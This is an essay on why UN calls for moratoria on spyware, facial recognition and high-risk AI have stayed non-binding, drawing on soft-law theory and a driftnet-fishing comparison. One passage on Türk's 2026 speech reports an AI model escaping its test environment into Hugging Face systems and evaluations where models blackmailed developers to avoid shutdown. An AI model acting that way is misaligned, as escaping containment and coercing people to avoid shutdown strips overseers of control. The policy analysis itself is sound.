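# Why UN calls for technology moratoria stay non-binding, and what this means for a frontier AI pause

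## The calls for a halt, and what would make one binding

A moratorium is a halt to an activity that, unlike a ban, ends on a set date or once some condition is met. Since 2019, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and several UN human rights experts have asked states for moratoria on spyware, remote biometric recognition, and AI systems that carry a high risk for human rights. Spyware is software that secretly takes data from a person's device, and companies often sell it to governments. Remote biometric recognition identifies people at a distance by their face, gait or other bodily features. None of these calls has led to an enforceable international halt.

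The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, adopts the UN's human rights resolutions and appoints independent experts to report on particular subjects, such as freedom of expression or the situation of human rights defenders. Most of these experts are called special rapporteurs. According to UN News' *Spyware*, they act in their individual capacity, are not UN staff and receive no salary. The High Commissioner, a senior UN official, heads the organisation's human rights office. Both the rapporteurs and the High Commissioner can report and recommend, but they cannot order a state to do anything.

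### The calls from 2019 to 2022

The series begins with *Surveillance and human rights*, a report dated 28 May 2019 by David Kaye, a law professor who was then UN special rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression. The report carries the Human Rights Council's name because it was submitted to the Council, but the recommendations are Kaye's own. He asked states for an "immediate moratorium" on exporting, selling, transferring, using and maintaining surveillance tools made by private companies until states had human rights safeguards in place. He had in mind tools ranging from phone-hacking software such as Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, to fake mobile phone towers and facial recognition.

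The request covered only tools that private companies develop, though Kaye noted that some states build theirs in-house. A government able to build its own tools could have complied fully and kept breaking into phones. Kaye asked companies for human rights checks, contract terms against abuse, audits and prompt reporting of misuse, but he did not ask them to stop selling.

In June 2019 Agnès Callamard, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, used nearly the same words in her report on the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. She applied them to tools going to "Saudi Arabia and other states", according to *The Dangerous Effects of Unregulated Commercial Spyware* (2019) by Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group that traces spyware. Member states sidestepped Kaye's request and instead commissioned a report on the technology's impact on human rights, according to Computer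 Weekly's *UN special rapporteurs call for surveillance tech moratorium*.

In July 2021 the journalism non-profit Forbidden Stories and Amnesty International exposed the use of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware against the phones of hundreds of journalists, human rights defenders and political leaders. NSO denied involvement. In August eight Council-appointed experts, three of them special rapporteurs, asked for a worldwide moratorium under which no state would let surveillance technology be sold or transferred until robust regulation existed. They complained that the international community had ignored Kaye's 2019 call, and pressed Israel to disclose how it had reviewed NSO's exports. Kaye had also asked states to stop using the tools, but the August call covered only sale and transfer, so a government that already owned spyware could have kept using it.

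A month later Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, extended the idea to AI. In her United Nations report of 13 September 2021 on privacy in the digital age, she recommended that states ban AI applications that cannot be used in line with international human rights law. She also recommended moratoria on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, until adequate safeguards exist, and a separate moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, with its own conditions for lifting it. The Council adopted a resolution on privacy at the same session. Campaigners at the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) welcomed parts of it, but thought it essential that the Council go further and champion the experts' moratorium.

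In April 2022, Costa Rica's government became the first to back a spyware moratorium. Catalina Devandas, its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, called for an immediate moratorium on the use of spyware until a regulatory framework that protects human rights is in force. She made the call at a virtual side event of the Human Rights Council's 49th session rather than by tabling a resolution. In *Stop Pegasus*, Access Now, the digital rights group that co-hosted the event, described other governments as "largely silent" on Pegasus, even as reports of new infections continued.

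In a report later in 2022, the UN human rights office repeated the call and widened it. It recommended moratoria on selling and using surveillance systems, both within countries and across borders. Its examples included hacking tools and biometric technology for identifying or classifying people in public places. Unlike Kaye's call, this one was not limited to privately developed tools, so on paper it also covered spyware that states developed themselves.

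### From moratoria to red lines

Since 2023 the emphasis has shifted from temporary halts towards permanent limits. UN News' *Regulation essential to curb AI for surveillance, disinformation* reports that in June 2023 a group of Council-appointed experts called for "urgent and strict regulatory red lines" on technologies that claim to recognise emotion or gender. They wanted governments to avoid some technologies altogether. Their advice on humanitarian crises was closer to the earlier calls for temporary halts, urging restraint in data collection and targeted surveillance until data protection safeguards are in place.

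Gina Romero, the special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, went further in a report of 21 April 2026. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* says she recommended strict prohibitions on highly invasive spyware, mass surveillance and the indiscriminate use of facial recognition, and urged the UN to adopt binding legal standards. That month, Romero and other rapporteurs also issued a joint statement that called many surveillance tools and activities "often incompatible with international human rights obligations" and asked for stronger safeguards, according to JURIST's *UN rights experts concerned over increasing use of intrusive surveillance technologies* (2026). When Romero presented her report to the Council on 23 June, states and campaign groups acknowledged the threat to civic space. *On the State's Radar* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that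 the discussion also dwelt on how hard it is to regulate fast-moving technology without restricting rights.

The current High Commissioner, Volker Türk, has applied the idea of red lines to AI as a whole. On 7 September 2026, he asked the Council for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026), as well as independent verification and common safety limits (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). A week later, he sent an open letter to countries and to the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), whereas Kaye had addressed his call for a moratorium only to states. Türk wrote that the companies' voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026).

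The new wording is stricter in one respect, since a red line does not lapse once safeguards are in place. But it does not change the legal standing of a rapporteur, who can still only recommend a prohibition.

### Soft law and the three scales

Lawyers call texts of this kind soft law, meaning written international norms, such as resolutions, reports and declarations, that state what conduct is expected without creating a legal duty. Shelton's *Soft Law* (2008) divides them into primary and secondary. Primary soft law consists of non-treaty norms addressed to the international community or to all members of an organisation. The usual example is a declaration of the UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote. Secondary soft law comes from bodies and individuals who apply existing norms, among whom Shelton lists special rapporteurs. The calls by Kaye, Bachelet and their successors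 are secondary soft law. That makes them weaker than they may sound, because no government has to agree to a rapporteur's recommendation before it is published under the UN emblem.

How soft is soft? Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, answer with three scales, each running from low to high.

Obligation is the degree to which a norm legally binds the states it concerns. A state that breaks a binding commitment is legally responsible for the breach and owes reparation, and the injured state may take proportionate countermeasures. If a state ignores a non-binding text, other states can complain and apply political pressure, but they have no legal claim.

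Precision is how exactly a norm defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Abbott and colleagues contrast a speed limit of 50 miles per hour with an instruction not to drive recklessly. Vague rules like the second can work in a national legal system because courts interpret them case by case. International courts are fewer and states seldom use them, so a vague international norm usually leaves each state to interpret its own obligations. A more precise rule is not necessarily stricter, since "drive slowly" may restrain a cautious driver more than a generous speed limit does.

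Delegation is the extent to which states give a third party authority to interpret a norm, apply it and settle disputes about it. It ranges from a forum for negotiation at the low end to a court with binding rulings at the high end.

An agreement can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. The 1985 Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer bound its parties, but mostly in general terms. The Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later but still delegated little authority. Agenda 21, the plan of action from the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, is highly detailed but not binding.

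A worked example places three kinds of instrument on all three scales. The entries are judgements, and rough ones.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A special rapporteur's recommendation (Kaye, 2019) | Low: advice from an individual expert | Mixed: a clear list of acts to stop, a loose condition for resuming them | Low: nobody has authority to rule on whether a state has complied |
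| A General Assembly resolution on state conduct | Low: a recommendation, though one that states have voted on | As high or low as the drafters choose | Usually low: at most, a request for reports |
| An arms treaty with international inspectors | High: law for every state that joins | High: defined weapons, limits and deadlines | Moderate: inspectors establish facts, and states mostly decide what follows |

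Kaye tried to raise the delegation entry in the first row by recommending that the UN create a working group or task force to monitor abuses of digital surveillance. This would have added monitoring without making the moratorium any more binding. Abbott and colleagues point out that many General Assembly declarations set out what look like unconditional obligations, although the Assembly has no formal legislative power. A reader who judges these declarations by their verbs will therefore overestimate how binding they are.

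Abbott and colleagues code the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as low on delegation, although these treaties are famous for inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for instance, each side sent its own inspectors to the other's sites, so verification involved no third party. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors work for an international organisation, scores higher. Most arms control agreements also weaken the obligation to comply by letting a party withdraw if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

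Shelton would object to part of this exercise because, in her view, governments treat bindingness as binary. Their negotiators know whether they are signing law or something else, and law "does not have a sliding scale of bindingness". She counts a treaty clause that merely tells states to "endeavour" to do something as law, while Abbott and colleagues would score it lower on obligation. The disagreement makes no difference to the surveillance calls, which are non-binding by her test and near the bottom of the obligation scale. It matters more for designing a better instrument, since someone who thinks only in terms of binding and non-binding will overlook gains from sharper wording or an outside monitor.

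### Binding, obeyed, leading to law

People who say that a UN call "failed" may mean that it did not legally bind anyone, that states did not do what it called for, or that it did not later lead to a binding rule. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance out of their definition of legalization. If a norm had to be obeyed to count as law, nobody could investigate whether legalizing a norm leads to compliance.

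A text's legal status does not determine whether states comply with it. Abbott and colleagues note that states expect some formally binding "political treaties" to lapse in practice when interests change. Shelton finds that compliance with some non-binding norms is extremely good and would probably have been no better under a treaty. Her examples of soft law at work include the General Assembly's action against driftnet fishing. She also reports some evidence that states comply less with non-binding norms overall, but notes that such norms tend to be more demanding than a treaty would be. Often the realistic alternative to a non-binding text was no text. The neglect of Kaye's call therefore does not show that a treaty would have worked, and a treaty may never have been achievable.

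Whether soft law becomes binding varies just as much. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights began as an explicitly non-binding standard, and binding covenants followed. The General Assembly's 1981 declaration against religious intolerance took twenty years to negotiate and had not led to a treaty by the time Shelton wrote. Norms can also become binding within a country when its parliament writes them into national law, even while they remain non-binding between states.

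None of the calls for a halt on surveillance technology was legally binding, and compliance has been poor. The 2021 experts said that states had ignored the 2019 request, and the UN human rights office found in 2022 that most authorities were still running biometric surveillance systems without a legal basis.

In a June 2026 statement to the Council, the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, described a binding EU ban on AI-based untargeted facial recognition and on the untargeted scraping of facial images. The ban came after Bachelet's report and overlaps with what she had asked for, but it is hard to credit her with it because the report already cited the EU's proposal for an AI law. The EU rules are also regional, and they are prohibitions rather than a moratorium. They show that binding limits on this technology are possible among states that already share a legislature, which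 the UN's members do not.

### The explanations to be tested

Proposals for a frontier AI pause ask companies or governments to stop or slow work on the most capable models until a set date or until a safety condition is met. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier" through a coordinated slowdown, and his rivals Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026).

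Whether a frontier AI pause would be as ineffective as the surveillance moratoria depends on why those had so little effect. Their lack of binding force cannot fully explain it, because states largely observed the UN's non-binding moratorium on driftnet fishing. Another possible explanation is that governments want spyware and facial recognition for their own police and intelligence services, so the calls asked them to give up something they value. If so, states should resist a moratorium most when it would restrict their own use, and less when it would restrict somebody else.

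Vague drafting may also be to blame. If it is unclear which systems a halt covers or what would end it, even willing governments don't know what to do, and the others have an excuse not to act. If that is the problem, clearer wording should win more support. Another possible obstacle is commercial opposition, since companies with products to sell have reason to fight a halt. In that case, rules should be weaker where the industry is strong.

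Reciprocity and verification are less often mentioned. Reciprocity is the gain a state gets from other states' restraint in return for its own, as when countries fish the same stock or face each other's missiles. A government that stops spying on its own dissidents gains very little when a neighbour does the same. Verification is checking that other parties are keeping an agreement. Spyware works by escaping notice, and Kaye observed that nearly everything the public knows about the industry came from outside forensic researchers and investigative reporters. A state may reasonably hesitate to rely on a promise if only a handful of laboratories could detect a breach.

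## Bodies that can recommend but not oblige

The simplest explanation for why the calls for a moratorium on surveillance technology stayed non-binding is that nobody who made them had the power to give orders. The founding texts of the UN's human rights bodies confirm this. But governments wrote those texts, which would have allowed governments to go much further in 2019 than they did.

### What each body may do

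The General Assembly created the post of High Commissioner in December 1993 through resolution 48/141, which gave the holder principal responsibility for the UN's human rights work, under the direction and authority of the Secretary-General. The tasks it lists include making recommendations to UN bodies, giving technical help to governments that ask for it, and engaging all governments in dialogue. The resolution does not let the High Commissioner issue orders, impose penalties or take governments to court. Bachelet's 2021 calls for moratoria rested on this mandate, as do Türk's red lines.

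The General Assembly created the Human Rights Council in March 2006 through resolution 60/251. The Council can address human rights violations and make recommendations about them. It can also recommend to the Assembly how human rights law should develop. This is its most useful power for anyone who wants a binding moratorium, because such recommendations can lead to treaties. The closest thing to a sanction is the Assembly's power to suspend a Council member for gross and systematic violations by a two-thirds vote, which it used against Libya in 2011 and Russia in 2022. A suspended state loses its seat but is not ordered to change its conduct.

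A year later the Council set its working rules in *Institution-building of the United Nations Human Rights Council* (2007), usually cited as resolution 5/1. Governments, international organisations, campaign groups and individuals may nominate candidates for special rapporteur. The Council's president proposes one name for each vacancy and the Council approves it. People with decision-making posts in government may not serve, and nobody may hold the same mandate for more than six years. These rules protect the experts' independence, but the Council still renews thematic mandates, such as Kaye's, for three years at a time and can merge or end them.

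The UN's financial crisis has already led to cuts in reporting and resources for about one in four thematic mandates, according to ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a set of conclusions that campaign groups drew from the Human Rights Council's autumn session.

Resolution 5/1 also sets out the procedure for the universal periodic review, in which governments examine every UN member's human rights record in turn. One government could use it to recommend that another stop buying spyware. The state under review then says which recommendations it supports, and the Council notes the rest. The state is mainly responsible for carrying out the result. If a state persistently refuses to cooperate, the Council promises to address the matter "as appropriate", after exhausting all efforts to encourage it to cooperate. ISHR names Nicaragua and the United States as persistent refusers.

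The General Assembly has a wider remit. Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter let it discuss anything within the Charter's scope, including disarmament, and start studies to encourage the development of international law, but on these subjects it too can only make recommendations. Its decisions bind members on some internal matters, above all how much each pays into the budget, but not on what technology they buy, sell or build.

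The Security Council is the exception. Under Article 25, UN members agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions, and it has used this power to make general rules. It required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism in 2001, and to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups in 2004. The Council could in principle impose a worldwide halt to spyware exports, or to the training of frontier AI models, in the same way.

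The Security Council could impose a binding moratorium, but it would first have to find a threat to international peace, and then win nine of its fifteen votes with no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Global Issues reports that Türk identified companies in China and the United States as the leaders in frontier AI. Either government could therefore veto a moratorium on its own industry.

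### From a report to an enforceable pause

An expert's recommendation must go through several stages before anyone can enforce it. The rapporteur reports to the Council, and a majority of the Council has to take up the recommendation in a resolution. If the aim is a binding rule, the resolution has to open treaty negotiations. Governments then agree on a text, the General Assembly adopts it, and states sign and ratify it. Once enough states have ratified the treaty, it enters into force, but only for those that joined. Each of these states must then adjust its own law so that an export office can refuse a licence or a court can punish a seller, and companies there are not bound until it does.

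The convention against enforced disappearance shows how long a treaty can take when talks go well. Governments began negotiating in January 2003, the Council approved the text in June 2006, and the Assembly adopted it that December. The convention entered into force in December 2010, after the twentieth ratification, and neither the United States nor China had joined by then. If talks on a spyware treaty had opened in July 2019 and followed the same timetable, the treaty would enter into force around the middle of 2027. States could save some of that time by agreeing to apply the treaty provisionally before then, but they would still need to agree on a text first.

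The Council did not take up Kaye's call. He presented his report there on 26 June 2019 and described a "surveillance free-for-all" in which states and industry were in effect collaborating. By the end of the session on 12 July, the Council had adopted its resolution on new digital technologies, which commissioned a study of their impact on human rights. The resolution cited several earlier resolutions and reports but did not mention Kaye's, according to Computer Weekly's *UN resolution ignores special rapporteur's call for halt to spyware sales*. Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea submitted the resolution, and the United Kingdom, Turkey, North Macedonia and Australia were among the others that agreed to it.

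The study went to the Council's Advisory Committee, a group of 18 experts that resolution 5/1 describes as a "think-tank". The Committee works at the Council's direction, advises only when the Council asks, and may not adopt resolutions. So the Council, which already had a specific recommendation from its own expert, asked for general advice from a group with less freedom to choose its subject.

The resolution dealt with digital technology as a whole, and a study is a reasonable way to begin on such a large subject. But the study was a poor substitute for what Kaye had proposed, because sales could continue in the meantime. At a conference the day after the session closed, he said he was not "sanguine" about how governments would respond, judging by the reaction so far.

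The Council adopted further resolutions under the title *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* in July 2021, 2023 and 2025, the last without a vote. No moratorium followed. The experts who complained in August 2021 that the world had ignored Kaye's call did so less than a month after the Council adopted that year's resolution. Global Partners Digital (2023), a digital rights organisation that followed the 2023 negotiations, lists the same six lead sponsors as in 2019 and notes that they chose to focus on AI.

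Brazil and Germany started a separate series of resolutions on privacy at the General Assembly in 2013, after Edward Snowden disclosed American mass surveillance. The Council has its own version of the series, and adopted *Right to privacy in the digital age* (2023) on 12 October of that year. That resolution didn't lead to a halt either, although the UN human rights office had renewed its call for one the year before.

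More reports followed. The latest, which the High Commissioner published on 18 June 2026, covers what human rights law requires of states at every stage in the life of an AI system. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes the report's central concept as human rights due diligence, the checks an organisation uses to find and prevent harm to people's rights. Due diligence can improve how a company sells a product, but it does not take the product off the market while the checks are being designed, as a moratorium was meant to do.

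Governments have come closer to endorsing a halt in the General Assembly, which adopted a US-drafted resolution on AI in March 2024. Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 120 other states backed the resolution and that it passed without a vote. *UN adopts first AI resolution focused on safety* (2024), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says the Assembly called on members to stop using AI in ways that violate human rights law or put it at risk.

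This resembles the ban that Bachelet recommended in 2021. But the Assembly appointed nobody to judge which systems fail that test, so each government decides for itself. The resolution also leaves out military AI. Those terms help explain why 120 governments could sign up to a halt, and it is unclear which of them, if any, had to switch off a system.

### Whether missing powers explain the outcome

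The Council can start work on binding law, so its weakness alone may not explain why its calls for moratoria stay non-binding. In spring 2025 it set up a working group, open to all governments, to draft a legally binding instrument on the rights of older persons. Resolution 58/13, which created the group, passed by consensus, according to the Universal Rights Group, a Geneva think tank that keeps a database of Council resolutions. The main sponsors were Argentina, Brazil, Gambia, the Philippines and Slovenia, and the estimated cost was $985,800.

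Any government could have proposed the same for spyware, because even states without a seat on the Council can sponsor drafts. Costa Rica, the first state to back a moratorium, made its appeal at a side event instead.

A proposal also would not have needed everyone's consent. In 2024 the Council adopted a resolution on the war in Sudan with 23 votes in favour, 12 against and 12 abstentions, so fewer than half of its 47 members supported it. The Universal Rights Group's records show that the Council more often acts by consensus on technology, as it did in 2025 on neurotechnology and on the protection of human rights defenders in the digital age. Consensus makes it harder for governments to disown a text they have accepted, but it also gives the most reluctant member a great deal of say over the wording. Sponsors who wanted a moratorium could have forced a vote and found out who opposed it.

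The comparison with older persons is a little unfair to the Council. A General Assembly working group had discussed older people's rights for about fourteen years before the Council acted, and such a treaty does not require any intelligence service to give up a tool. Opening negotiations also guarantees little. In 2014 the Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start work on a treaty about transnational companies and human rights. The United States and several EU members, home to many of the companies concerned, voted against. Ten years later the Council was still approving extra support for the talks, at a cost of about $1.27 million.

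Any government with an export licensing system could also have stopped issuing licences as soon as Kaye reported, without waiting for the UN. Computer Weekly's analysis of British figures found that in 2018 the United Kingdom exported equipment for intercepting telecommunications to at least 20 countries. They included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, and two sponsors of the 2019 resolution, Singapore and South Korea. Since 2015 Britain had licensed £75 million worth of spyware and surveillance technology. An official who can grant a licence can usually refuse one, so Britain had the legal power to stop these sales without the Council.

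Governments could ignore Kaye without legal consequences because he had no power to bind them. That doesn't explain why so many wanted to ignore him, since most had followed the resolutions on driftnet fishing, which were also non-binding.

### Why states choose soft law

States often choose to make their agreements non-binding. Guzman and Meyer (2010) find this puzzling, because two large companies that had fought for months over the terms of a contract would seldom declare it unenforceable. *International Soft Law* offers four explanations for why soft law is so popular.

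The least important reason for choosing a non-binding text, in their view, is convenience. Sometimes states only need to settle on a common rule, and once they have one, no state gains by departing from it. A non-binding text is then sufficient and may be easier to produce. This explanation hardly fits spyware, because a government that wants to read its opponents' messages always has a reason to depart from the rule.

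Their more interesting theory, loss avoidance, holds that a state that breaks a promise damages its reputation and invites retaliation. Breaking a binding promise harms it more than breaking a non-binding one, so binding promises deter more breaches. Court-awarded damages move money from the offender to the victim, but no other state gains the reputation that the offender loses, and retaliation hurts both sides. States that want the largest joint benefit therefore have to weigh the breaches that a treaty would prevent against the greater damage from those that happen anyway.

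Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this can favour soft law. Suppose a breach destroys 10 units of value for the parties jointly, and lost reputation and retaliation destroy a further *S* units. If *p* is the probability of a breach, the expected joint loss is *p* × (10 + *S*). Under a non-binding text, let *p* be 30% and *S* be 2, which gives an expected loss of 3.6. Under a treaty, let *p* fall to 20% and *S* rise to 20, which gives an expected loss of 6. The parties are then better off with the non-binding text, even though they will break it more often. The treaty would be better here only if it cut the probability of a breach below 12%, which it would be unlikely to do if breaches were hard to detect.

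Guzman and Meyer's third explanation, which they call the delegation theory, concerns rules that may become outdated. By delegation they mean that states leave room for one state or a group to change a rule by openly departing from it and getting the others to follow, not that states hand decisions to a court or an inspector. Departing from a non-binding rule has milder consequences, so the rule can evolve without formal renegotiation. Governments often make a similar argument about technology, that binding law would be out of date before it took effect. This argument is weaker against a moratorium than against a permanent rule, because a moratorium is temporary.

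The remaining explanation is "international common law", the non-binding interpretations that tribunals and international organisations give of binding rules. A state normally has to consent before a new obligation binds it. But states that want more cooperation can set up a body to interpret existing obligations, and this can shift expectations even for states that would never have agreed to more in a negotiation.

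This comes closest to what Kaye and Bachelet were doing. Both started from binding law, in particular the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. But their calls for moratoria went beyond interpreting that law. Reading the covenant as requiring safeguards on surveillance is a smaller step than finding in it a duty to stop all sales until the safeguards exist, so a government could accept everything the experts said about privacy and still reject the halt.

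The other three theories fit the surveillance calls less well, because they are about states that have struck a bargain and want it to work. No government had promised another anything on spyware. Guzman and Meyer give an example of states keeping to a bargain that had no legal force. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear arms with the Soviet Union in 1979, but the United States never ratified it, and in 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would not try to. But Reagan said the United States would abide by the terms as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides applied them for several years. Kaye's request was not based on any such bargain, so states would have had to reach one before they could make it binding.

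### Türk's appeal and the UN's new AI bodies

Frontier AI reached the Council in the same way, with the High Commissioner asking for something he could not impose. "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged, but where is the action?" Türk asked in his speech of 7 September 2026. He was unusually concrete when he suggested where a limit might lie. He considers AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Stanciuc points out that both had precedents. OpenAI had confirmed in July that one of its models broke out of a closed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several laboratories had published evaluations in which blackmail occurred.

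Türk wanted "cast-iron guarantees" on safety and security, according to Raja's *UN* (2026), an account of the speech for the Third World Network. He asked for red lines from the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains. Including the second group extends the appeal's reach, since only a few countries make the advanced chips that frontier models depend on, or the machines that make those chips.

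His open letter a week later was more specific about national law. Global Issues reports that he asked host countries to make companies report serious incidents, to verify AI systems' capabilities, and to require human rights due diligence. Türk has no power to enact these measures himself, but legislatures do. He wrote that the few states with leading AI companies have "a particular obligation" to hold them accountable, and he wanted China and the United States to align their approaches so that competition would not turn into a "race to the bottom". He also welcomed Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown, but insisted that governments must also act.

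These requests seek limits and supervision while development continues. The demand for a full halt came from outside the UN, in an appeal that the Business and Human Rights Centre lists as *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

States had brought competing proposals on AI to the session, according to Arete News. On 6 October the Council adopted resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI and human rights. The law professor Yuval Shany summarises it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. Thirteen states from four UN regional groups co-sponsored the text, and it passed without a vote. The Council affirmed that international law applies to the design, development and use of AI. It called on states to consider human rights when writing their own AI rules and to take appropriate measures against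 harm, allowing for different national circumstances and capacities.

Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. Türk had asked for common limits, but the Council left each government to decide which measures are appropriate. The campaign groups whose views ISHR published were glad that the text included environmental harm and economic rights, but regretted that it did not deal sufficiently with AI-enabled surveillance.

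The UN also has two newer AI institutions, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 by resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research. The Assembly asked for annual reports that are relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others exchange views, and its co-chairs summarise the discussion. Neither institution can order an inspection or a pause, and their remit excludes military AI.

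These bodies could still help states reach a future agreement. A scientific panel that most governments trust could help them agree on what counts as a dangerous capability, and without some agreement on that they cannot easily negotiate a halt. But even bodies with such limited powers have become contentious. In late November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI in development, and addressing support for the panel and the Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies, and the European Union objected that it was meant to influence a separate UN process before the substantive discussions had taken place. Zambia abstained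 because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue.

The vote was about how governments should discuss AI, not whether to limit it. Russia had introduced the draft, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, as the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December. In March 2024, more than 120 states had backed an American text on AI without a vote, but by the end of 2026 governments could not agree on a resolution about how to discuss the subject. Giving the UN stronger powers over AI would require far more agreement.

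### A halt by national order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the law and national security publication Lawfare, describes the Anthropic episode and argues that companies now face a licensing system in practice. A June executive order had called only for a voluntary framework, under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

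The Commerce Department's action is almost the reverse of Kaye's recommendation in obligation, precision and delegation. It bound the company, applied to two particular models, and needed no treaty, no vote in Geneva and no international body to interpret it. It also took effect in less time than the Council needed to adopt a resolution commissioning a study.

It has serious limits as a model for a frontier AI pause. The Department withdrew finished models from use, which is different from stopping a company from training the next one. It acted under one country's law, so developers in China could continue. A government that can impose a halt on its own can also lift it on its own, without having to explain why.

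The episode suggests that weak UN bodies are a smaller obstacle for frontier AI than for spyware. Dozens of governments buy spyware, and companies in many countries sell it, so a halt has to bind many states to have much effect. The leading frontier AI companies are concentrated in two countries. If the US and Chinese governments both wanted a pause, they could impose most of it through their own regulators, without waiting for a majority at the Human Rights Council or a treaty with twenty ratifications. But neither can give orders to the other's companies, so each would have to be persuaded that the other was stopping too.

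## A non-binding moratorium that states carried out: driftnet fishing

The squid fleets of the North Pacific stopped using driftnets by the end of 1992, even though the General Assembly resolutions asking for a halt were not binding. Within two years of the first resolution, the three governments with the largest fleets had agreed to stop. Much of the pressure on them came from American trade law, though, so it is not clear how much credit the resolutions deserve.

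### The nets and the fleets

A driftnet is a wall of thin nylon mesh that hangs between floats and weights, drifts with the current and entangles whatever swims into it. Japanese crews fishing for squid set nets nine or ten metres deep in the late afternoon and began hauling them in before sunrise. Observers aboard the fleet in 1989 recorded an average of 1,186 net panels per set, which the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, estimates as 39 to 50 kilometres of net.

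Japanese boats began using driftnets for squid in 1978 because they caught more than jigging, which uses lines and lures. South Korea followed in 1979 with three vessels and Taiwan in 1980 with twelve. By 1988 the FAO counted 463 Japanese, 166 Taiwanese and 141 South Korean vessels. If all 770 had each set 40 kilometres of net on the same night, the nets laid end to end would have reached three quarters of the way around the Earth. Other fleets used driftnets for salmon and tuna, and the General Assembly put the worldwide total at more than a thousand vessels.

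Driftnets set for squid also caught many other animals. In 1990, 74 American, Japanese and Canadian observers sailed on 74 Japanese vessels, about a tenth of Japan's squid driftnet fishery. *International Regulation of Driftnet Fishing*, a 1993 law review note, reports that they recorded 7.9 million squid, 3.2 million pomfret (a fish), 81,956 blue sharks, 30,464 seabirds and 1,758 dolphins. If those vessels were typical, the Japanese squid fleet alone entangled roughly 300,000 seabirds and 17,600 dolphins that year.

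Driftnet crews in the South Pacific caught almost 25,000 tons of albacore tuna in the 1988–89 season, much of it too young to have bred. The region's island states depended heavily on fishing, and in November 1989 they and their neighbours concluded the Wellington Convention, a regional treaty under which members forbid nets longer than 2.5 kilometres in their waters and turn driftnet vessels away from their ports.

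### From rival drafts to a dated halt

The General Assembly considered two drafts that autumn. The United States and 17 other countries proposed a moratorium from 30 June 1992 unless governments agreed that the damage could be prevented. Japan proposed regulation based on scientific data, with a moratorium only if the data confirmed the need for one. Nobody yet had good data, so the American draft would have halted the fishing, while the Japanese draft would have let it continue.

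After informal talks, David Payton of New Zealand, vice-chairman of the committee handling the subject, put forward a compromise draft titled *Large-scale pelagic driftnet fishing and its impacts on the living marine resources* (1989). The Assembly adopted the draft by consensus on 22 December as *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 44/225* (1989).

Its central recommendation was that "moratoria should be imposed" by 30 June 1992 on all open-sea fishing with large-scale driftnets. A region could avoid the moratorium, or lift it later, if effective conservation measures were in place to prevent "unacceptable impact". Those measures had to be based on "statistically sound analysis" done jointly by the parties with an interest in the region's fish. A fishing state therefore could not exempt itself with its own study, and if it and its critics could not agree on the analysis, the moratorium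 went ahead.

The Assembly also recommended that driftnet fishing in the South Pacific end by 1 July 1991, that fleets elsewhere on the high seas stop expanding at once, and that governments review the scientific evidence by 30 June 1991.

The moratorium left out small-scale driftnet fishing in coastal waters, on which many people in poorer countries depended, but it did not say how long a net had to be to count as large-scale. This hardly mattered in the North Pacific, where nets 40 kilometres long were clearly large-scale. The 2.5-kilometre limit from the Wellington Convention later appeared in European Union and Indian Ocean rules.

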